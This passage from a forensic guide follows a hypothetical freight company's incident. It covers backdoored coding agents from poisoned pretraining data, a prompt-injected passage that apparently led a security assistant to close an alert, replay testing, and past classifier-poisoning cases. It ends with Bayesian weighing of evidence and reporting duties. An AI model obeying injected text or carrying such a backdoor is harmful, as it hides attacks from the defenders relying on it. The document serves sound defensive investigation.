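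Poisoned training can have the same result. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. A company could download either from an outside supplier.

Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three language models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the text, then turned each into an agent using clean data. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally on clean inputs. The attack still worked some of the time when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

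In all these cases, an unfamiliar program starts under an employee's account, as it would if the employee had opened a malicious attachment. The program can then steal files or contact an outside server without further action by the agent. An investigator who examined only the disk and the network logs could reasonably conclude this was an ordinary intrusion.

| Evidence | Ordinary intrusion | Agent steered by injected text | Agent with a backdoor |
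|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar program under an employee's account | Present | Present | Present |
| What started the program | A remote session, or a file the employee opened | The agent | The agent |
| The agent's session record | No matching command | The command, soon after the agent read the text | The command, perhaps with no text that explains it |
| The model's hash | Matches the approved model | Matches the approved model | Also matches, if the company approved a poisoned model |

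The operating system's record of which program started which is often the quickest way to tell these explanations apart. This record can be misleading if an intruder has used a stolen account to give the agent orders, but the session record should then contain those orders as a user's request. An intruder could also delete the session record, so the company should send a copy to another system as the agent works.

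The freight company's logs show that a remote session using the administrator's stolen password stopped the 31 silent sensors. The assistant had no permission to control the sensors and only closed the alert, so the company is dealing with an ordinary attack on its defensive software and a possible prompt injection that hid that attack.

### Replaying a tool whose answers vary

Unlike a classifier, a language model may give different answers to the same input, partly because it usually picks its words with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls that randomness, but the AI Now Institute notes that Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical answers even when it is set to zero, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 no longer lets users change the setting.

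A single replay is weak evidence. If a passage misleads a tool 35% of the time, as the best techniques did in Fetterman's tests, three replays will all give the right answer 27% of the time. Investigators need to repeat the test many times and compare how often the tool is wrong with and without the passage.

The freight company's investigators run the assistant 20 times on the complete text from 10 March, and it wrongly closes the alert 17 times. They then remove only the suspect passage and run the assistant another 20 times. This time it wrongly closes the alert once.

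The error rate is 85% with the passage and 5% without it. If the passage made no difference, the probability that 17 or more of the 18 errors would fall by chance in the group with the passage is about 1 in 5 million. The rates themselves are less certain because each group had only 20 runs. The 95% confidence intervals are 62% to 97% with the passage and 0.1% to 25% without it.

A passage with a weaker effect would need more runs to detect. If there had been seven errors in 20 runs with the passage and one in 20 without it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time. That is suggestive, but investigators who tested several suspect passages could expect to see such a result occasionally by chance.

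The comparison shows that the passage makes the tested assistant much more likely to close this alert. It can't prove that the passage caused the original error, because the assistant sometimes closes the alert when the passage is absent. At the measured rates, about one error in 17 would have happened anyway.

It also doesn't show whether the assistant followed an instruction or relied on a false statement. The passage falsely describes the outage as approved and also tells reviewers to close the alert. To separate the two, the investigators can run a third set of 20 with only the instruction removed. If the assistant still closes the alert about 17 times, the false statement was enough, and it might have fooled a human analyst too. If the errors drop to about one, the instruction was necessary. In a fourth set, they can replace the passage with neutral text of the same length, to check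 that shortening the input didn't change the verdict by itself.

Each run should start in a new session, with the memory and document store restored to their state on 10 March. Otherwise, the assistant might save a note in one run and read it in the next, and the 20 results would not be independent. The investigators should also block real actions and give the assistant stored results when it tries to look something up.

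An unannounced vendor update could invalidate the comparison. Suppose the investigators do all the runs with the passage on Monday and all the runs without it on Tuesday, and the vendor replaces the model on Monday night. The drop from 17 errors to one might then be due to the new model. Alternating the two kinds of run makes it much less likely that an update explains the drop, because it would affect both groups.

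Alternating runs with and without the passage doesn't help if the vendor updated the model between 10 March and the test, because the results would describe a model that may never have processed the original alert. If the new model made one error in 20 both with and without the passage, the passage could still have misled the old model, since the vendor might have trained the new one to ignore such instructions. A result of 17 errors with the passage and one without wouldn't establish how the old model responded either.

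The investigators should therefore ask the vendor for the exact version that closed the alert, including any filters and hidden instructions used with it. They can also rerun the company's stored test questions to check for an unannounced update, comparing error rates rather than single answers. If the vendor no longer has the March version, the company can say only that the passage misleads the current assistant.

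## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

The freight company knows that mislabelled training records made its March model miss the installer, but it doesn't know whether somebody mislabelled them on purpose. Retraining the model won't settle this, because honest mistakes and sabotage damage a model in the same way. The investigators have to judge how likely each explanation is. Past cases are some help, although few are public and most leave part of the question unresolved.

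### Attacks through shared samples and user reports

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. They all had the same compile time and equivalent text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that somebody had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus vendors still labelled them as ransomware.

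This is good evidence that somebody manufactured the samples. According to the ATLAS entry, the samples also poisoned classifiers' training data, but it names no affected classifier and gives no measurements. Someone trying out metame, or a malware author checking which variants antivirus products would catch, could have left the same files. A vendor could have tested for poisoning by training its classifier with and without the variants, then comparing how well the two versions detected working samples of the family.

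Microsoft's case is better documented. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder report that the company's automated systems issued three false detections on 7 March 2013, including one for a Brother printer installer. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder found that somebody had fed the systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of antivirus detection patterns the day before. Slides by Batchelder and Jia (2013) put the number at about 300 and show that the sender submitted the files to VirusTotal through Tor, which hides a user's address. Microsoft's automation classified the files as disguised malware and produced a detection that also matched clean code.

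Someone almost certainly put the detection patterns into the 300 clean files deliberately, since it is hard to think of an accident that would do so. Rerunning the automation without those files would have confirmed that they caused the errors. The case differs from the freight company's because the attack caused false alarms rather than missed malware, and because the "automated systems" that Jia and Batchelder mention may not have included a trained model.

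Nobody has established who uploaded the doctored files that led antivirus products to flag genuine programs. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) reported for Reuters that two anonymous former employees of the security company Kaspersky Lab had accused it of a secret campaign against competitors, including Microsoft. They said its engineers injected bad code into common programs and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rival products would flag the genuine programs. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that bad uploads from an unknown source had caused false detections in its own products in 2012. Boris Sharov, head of the competing Russian company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it wasn't clear to him that Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked another antivirus firm.

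The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, according to the Reuters passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*. Their general description resembles the attack on Microsoft, but Microsoft staff had presented that attack at a conference in 2013, so people with no inside knowledge could have described something similar. Internal orders or test files from the time, with hashes matching the files Microsoft received, would be much stronger evidence.

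Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". He attributes such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups, and honest disagreement between users seems an unlikely explanation at that scale. But he doesn't say whether the filter got any worse, so the case is evidence only of attempted poisoning. Google could have measured the effect by training one filter with the suspect reports and another without them, then testing both on stored mail already known to be spam or legitimate.

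### An evasion that resembled a backdoor

In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found that appending the same string of text to different malicious files could make the security company Cylance's AI detector accept them. Someone who saw only those results might suspect a backdoor triggered by the string.

According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers turned on detailed logging in the product and found that a second model could override the main one if a file had enough features of known good software. They then copied such features into malware. This was evasion, because nobody had tampered with the model and the disguise exploited a weakness already in the product.

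Cylance could have told the two apart by checking the model's hash and then searching the training data for the string. If the records containing it came from well-known programs, the weakness was probably accidental. If they came from a few obscure uploads, somebody might have planted them. Finding the same weakness in model versions older than those uploads would have ruled them out as its cause.

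### Why the cases give no reliable frequency

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS contains 68 case studies, of which 50 are exercises by researchers and 18 are incidents. The VirusTotal samples are the only incident that involves poisoning a defensive classifier. None of the seven incidents from 2025 or 2026 is a confirmed case of such poisoning. The closest is the Skynet malware, whose message to AI analysis tools failed in tests.

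Published records are too incomplete to show that poisoning is rare. ATLAS, for example, leaves out both the Gmail and the Microsoft attacks. Victims may also choose not to publish, and many would never find out. Customers complain when their antivirus software blocks a printer, but they may not notice malware that it misses. Even if they do, they can't trace the miss to poisoned data without old models and training snapshots. Microsoft's team found thousands more altered files in the months after the March 2013 attack only because it had started looking for them.

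The cases also don't show how often honest mistakes cause the same damage, because a catalogue of attacks is unlikely to include a faulty labelling script. The freight company needs the ratio of deliberate poisoning to honest error, and both numbers are unknown. The feed supplier's history would be a better guide, if the supplier has recorded past labelling errors and their causes. Otherwise, the investigators have to pick a starting figure and check how much their answer depends on it.

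### From prior odds to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change the odds between two explanations:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Odds can be converted into a probability by dividing them by the odds plus one. Odds of 3 to 1, for example, give a probability of 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

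The investigators compare deliberate poisoning with honest error. They start at odds of 1 to 20, meaning they would expect one in every 21 incidents where mislabelled records caused a miss to be deliberate. These odds and the figures in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| Evidence | Probability if deliberate | Probability if an honest error | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damage is concentrated in one malware family | 90% | 45% | 2 |
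| One new account supplied nearly all the bad records | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Detection recovers without the bad records | 95% | 95% | 1 |

The 45 files from one family that the March model newly missed are weaker evidence of an attack than they seem. An attacker would probably target a single family, but an accidental error could easily affect only one too.

The account that supplied 171 of the 180 records was ten days old when it began uploading them. An attacker has good reason to open a new account, whereas most honest mistakes should come from the established contributors who supply most of the files. Detection would recover after retraining under either explanation, so the recovery doesn't change the odds.

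The calculation is:

1/20 × 2 × 20 × 1 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of deliberate poisoning, a probability of 67%. If the investigators had started with odds of 1 to 200, the same evidence would give odds of 1 to 5, or 17%. Someone who thinks poisoning is very rare can therefore accept all the evidence and still believe this was probably a mistake.

The likelihood ratio for the new account matters as much as the starting odds:

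| Ratio for the new account | Starting at 1 to 20 | Starting at 1 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5% |
| 20 | 67% | 17% |
| 50 | 83% | 33% |

The supplier could help estimate this ratio. Suppose it has records of 60 honest labelling errors of a similar size, and three of them came from new accounts. The probability of this evidence under honest error would then be 5% rather than 2%, the ratio would fall from 20 to 8, and the final probability would be 44%.

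Where possible, the investigators should write down their ratios before they learn each result, because it is easy to exaggerate afterwards how well a fact fits the favoured theory. They should also look for evidence that could count against that theory. For example, they could check the account's other uploads, which the supplier hasn't yet disclosed. If the account also labelled other malware families harmless, that would suggest a faulty script. A ratio of 0.1 for that discovery would cut the odds to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%.

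The installer arrived four days after the March model went live, but this timing is only weak evidence of deliberate poisoning. According to the company's logs, files from this family had been arriving about twice a week all winter, and earlier models had caught them. At that rate, there was a 68% chance that at least one would arrive within four days even if nobody had planned it. If the chance was 80% under deliberate poisoning, the ratio of the two is only about 1.2, so the investigators leave the timing out.

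### Evidence that is not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way counts some evidence twice if the facts are connected. A new contributor who collects only one malware family and labels it wrongly would produce both the suspicious account and the concentration in one family. The investigators should ask how surprising the concentration is once they know about the account. If the account fully explains the concentration, its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 2, and the resulting probability is 50% instead of 67%.

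Antivirus verdicts are a more extreme example because vendors copy each other. In 2010, Kaspersky Lab uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal to draw attention to this. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had followed Kaspersky's lead and declared ten harmless files dangerous, according to a Reuters passage quoted by KrebsOnSecurity. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all the products did a week later. According to the copy of the Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, former Kaspersky employees said Microsoft was a target partly because many smaller companies followed its detections.

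Suppose one vendor's "malicious" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the file being malicious. Fourteen such verdicts, if independent, would have a combined ratio of 3 to the power of 14, or about 4.8 million. If the other 13 vendors copied the first, the combined ratio would still be 3.

An attacker can use this copying to spread a false label. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues developed AndroVenom, a method that embeds small malicious patterns in harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines label them as malware. Classifiers trained on those labels then learn from false examples. An honest mistake can spread between vendors in the same way, so finding the same wrong label at many companies does little to show whether it was deliberate. At the freight company, matching labels in other customers' deliveries would help confirm that the records came through the feed, but wouldn't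 show why they were wrong.

Repeated reports of an incident can also look like independent evidence. The entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the VirusTotal samples in the same words as ATLAS, so the two entries amount to one account. The two former Kaspersky employees said they belonged to the same small group, so they may have discussed their recollections.

The freight company's storage log and the supplier's delivery list are largely independent, because an intruder would have had to alter records at both organisations to make them agree on how the 180 files arrived.

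### Four claims to grade separately

"Somebody poisoned our classifier" combines several claims, some better supported than others. A report should state separately whether the model's behaviour changed, through what channel, whether anyone intended it, and who was responsible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also grade each claim in their example of the corrupted financial assistant. They note that investigators have no agreed vocabulary for uncertainty, so a report should define its terms. In the table, "high" means a probability above 95%.

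| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March model lost its ability to detect one family | High | Replay tests, and five retraining runs that reproduced the fault | An error in the archived models or extraction code |
| The cause was mislabelled records from the purchased feed | High | Recovery without those records, and the supplier's delivery list | Evidence that somebody altered the supplier's records |
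| Somebody mislabelled them on purpose | Unresolved, 17% to 67% | One new account supplied nearly all of them | The account's other uploads |
| A particular person or group was responsible | None | An account name, which may be false or stolen | Payment details, sign-in addresses or a link to the intruder |

A combined claim is less certain than any of its parts. If the first claim has a probability of 99%, the second 95% if the first is true, and the third 67% if both are true, the probability that somebody deliberately poisoned the model through the feed is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.67, or about 63%. Adding a claim about who did it would lower the probability further.

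Evidence for one claim can easily seem to support another. For example, a precise list of 180 records from a training data trace can make conclusions about the whole incident seem certain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating such techniques as indicators rather than automatic proof of cause, and considering whether a correctly functioning model caused the harm without any attack. The freight company's retraining runs make the causal claim much firmer than the trace alone would.

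Benefiting from an attack doesn't prove responsibility for it either. Bursztein describes many cases in which attackers artificially promoted other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished. At the freight company, whoever sent the installer benefited from the March model's fault, but may have known nothing about it.

The finding also has to cover the rest of the incident, including the 31 disabled sensors. It could read:

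> An intruder used an administrator's stolen password to disable 31 sensors. This was deliberate (high confidence). Separately, mislabelled records from a purchased feed caused the March model to miss the installer (high confidence). We have not established whether the mislabelling was deliberate. Our estimates of the probability that it was range from 17% to 67%, mainly because we do not know how common such attacks are. We have not identified the person behind the feed account or found evidence connecting them to the intruder. The supplier's record of the account's other uploads could change this assessment.

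The company therefore suffered an ordinary intrusion, and possibly an attack on its model as well.

### Interim steps that suit every explanation

The company can't leave its computers exposed for the weeks this investigation takes. Four steps are worth taking on the first day, before anyone knows the cause.

| Step | If it was an ordinary intrusion | If somebody attacked the model or its data | If it was drift or an honest fault |
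|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Keeps traces of the intruder | Keeps the altered model or records | Keeps the faulty update |
| Run a trusted earlier model and fixed rules alongside the current model | Adds a second check on new files | Covers gaps that the earlier model doesn't share | Covers whatever the update broke |
| Close the access route | Removes the intruder | Stops further changes | Costs some inconvenience |
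| Delay retraining until snapshots exist | Costs a few days of updates | Avoids overwriting the evidence and learning from more poison | Avoids repeating the fault |

Preserving evidence should not delay urgent containment. If the malware is still spreading, the company can disconnect the affected laptops from the network but leave them switched on, which keeps their memory intact.

An earlier model counts as trusted if its training data predates the suspect records and it passes the reference set. February's model would have caught the installer, but it may miss malware that appeared after its training. The company should therefore keep March's model running too and raise an alert if either model flags a file.

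This increases false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 100 harmless files a day, the two together will wrongly flag between 100 and 200, depending on how often they flag the same file. The company should check that its analysts can handle 200 a day.

Fixed rules don't depend on training data, so poisoning can't affect them. For example, the freight company could block installers that arrive as email attachments unless the publisher is on an approved list. Some companies would find this rule too strict to keep permanently, but most could manage it for a week or two. CoSAI also suggests stricter filters and human review as temporary measures.

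To close off access, the company has to change the stolen password, end sessions that are already open, replace any other credentials stored on the servers the intruder reached, and stop accepting labels from new accounts on the feed. It should do all of this even though the sign-in and the bad records may be unconnected, because the stolen password and the feed are both open routes into its systems.

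Someone needs the authority to take these steps quickly. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, and the legal team is consulted. CoSAI recommends deciding in advance who may disable a model or return to an earlier one.

Once the snapshots are safe, the company can correct the 180 labels, retrain the model, and test it before deployment. This repair is the same whether the probability of sabotage is 17% or 67%. The probability matters more for decisions such as whether to call the police or end the supplier's contract. Even at 17%, it makes sense to suspend the account and check everything else it uploaded, since both steps take little effort and a second group of poisoned records could do serious harm.

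### Reporting duties that depend on the diagnosis

Some legal deadlines will expire before investigators have traced any training records. The EU's NIS2 directive, as adopted in 2022, requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Significance depends on the disruption or damage, so an accidental fault can qualify.

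The diagnosis affects what the organisation has to report. Under NIS2, the early warning must state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and the final report must give the likely root cause. If NIS2 covers the freight company, the company can report a suspected malicious act on the first day, based on the stolen password, and leave the question about the training data for later.

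Duties under the EU AI Act depend more directly on whether an AI system was at fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and Article 26 requires organisations using those systems to inform the provider and the authorities. Most malware filters probably fall outside these duties, as they do the Act's logging rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

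The United States has several overlapping rules. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The Commission said at the time that accidental events can count, so an honest error isn't necessarily exempt. State laws on data breaches generally depend on whether an unauthorised person obtained personal information. Mislabelled training records alone would not normally meet that test, but the late-February intrusion might, because the intruder read several folders on the training server.

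CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once the final rule implementing it takes effect, so operators need to check the rule's status. Companies should also check for later changes to the NIS2 and SEC deadlines, and for differences between EU countries, which each apply NIS2 through their own laws. It is safest to involve lawyers as soon as the company declares an incident, while the 24-hour deadline can still be met.
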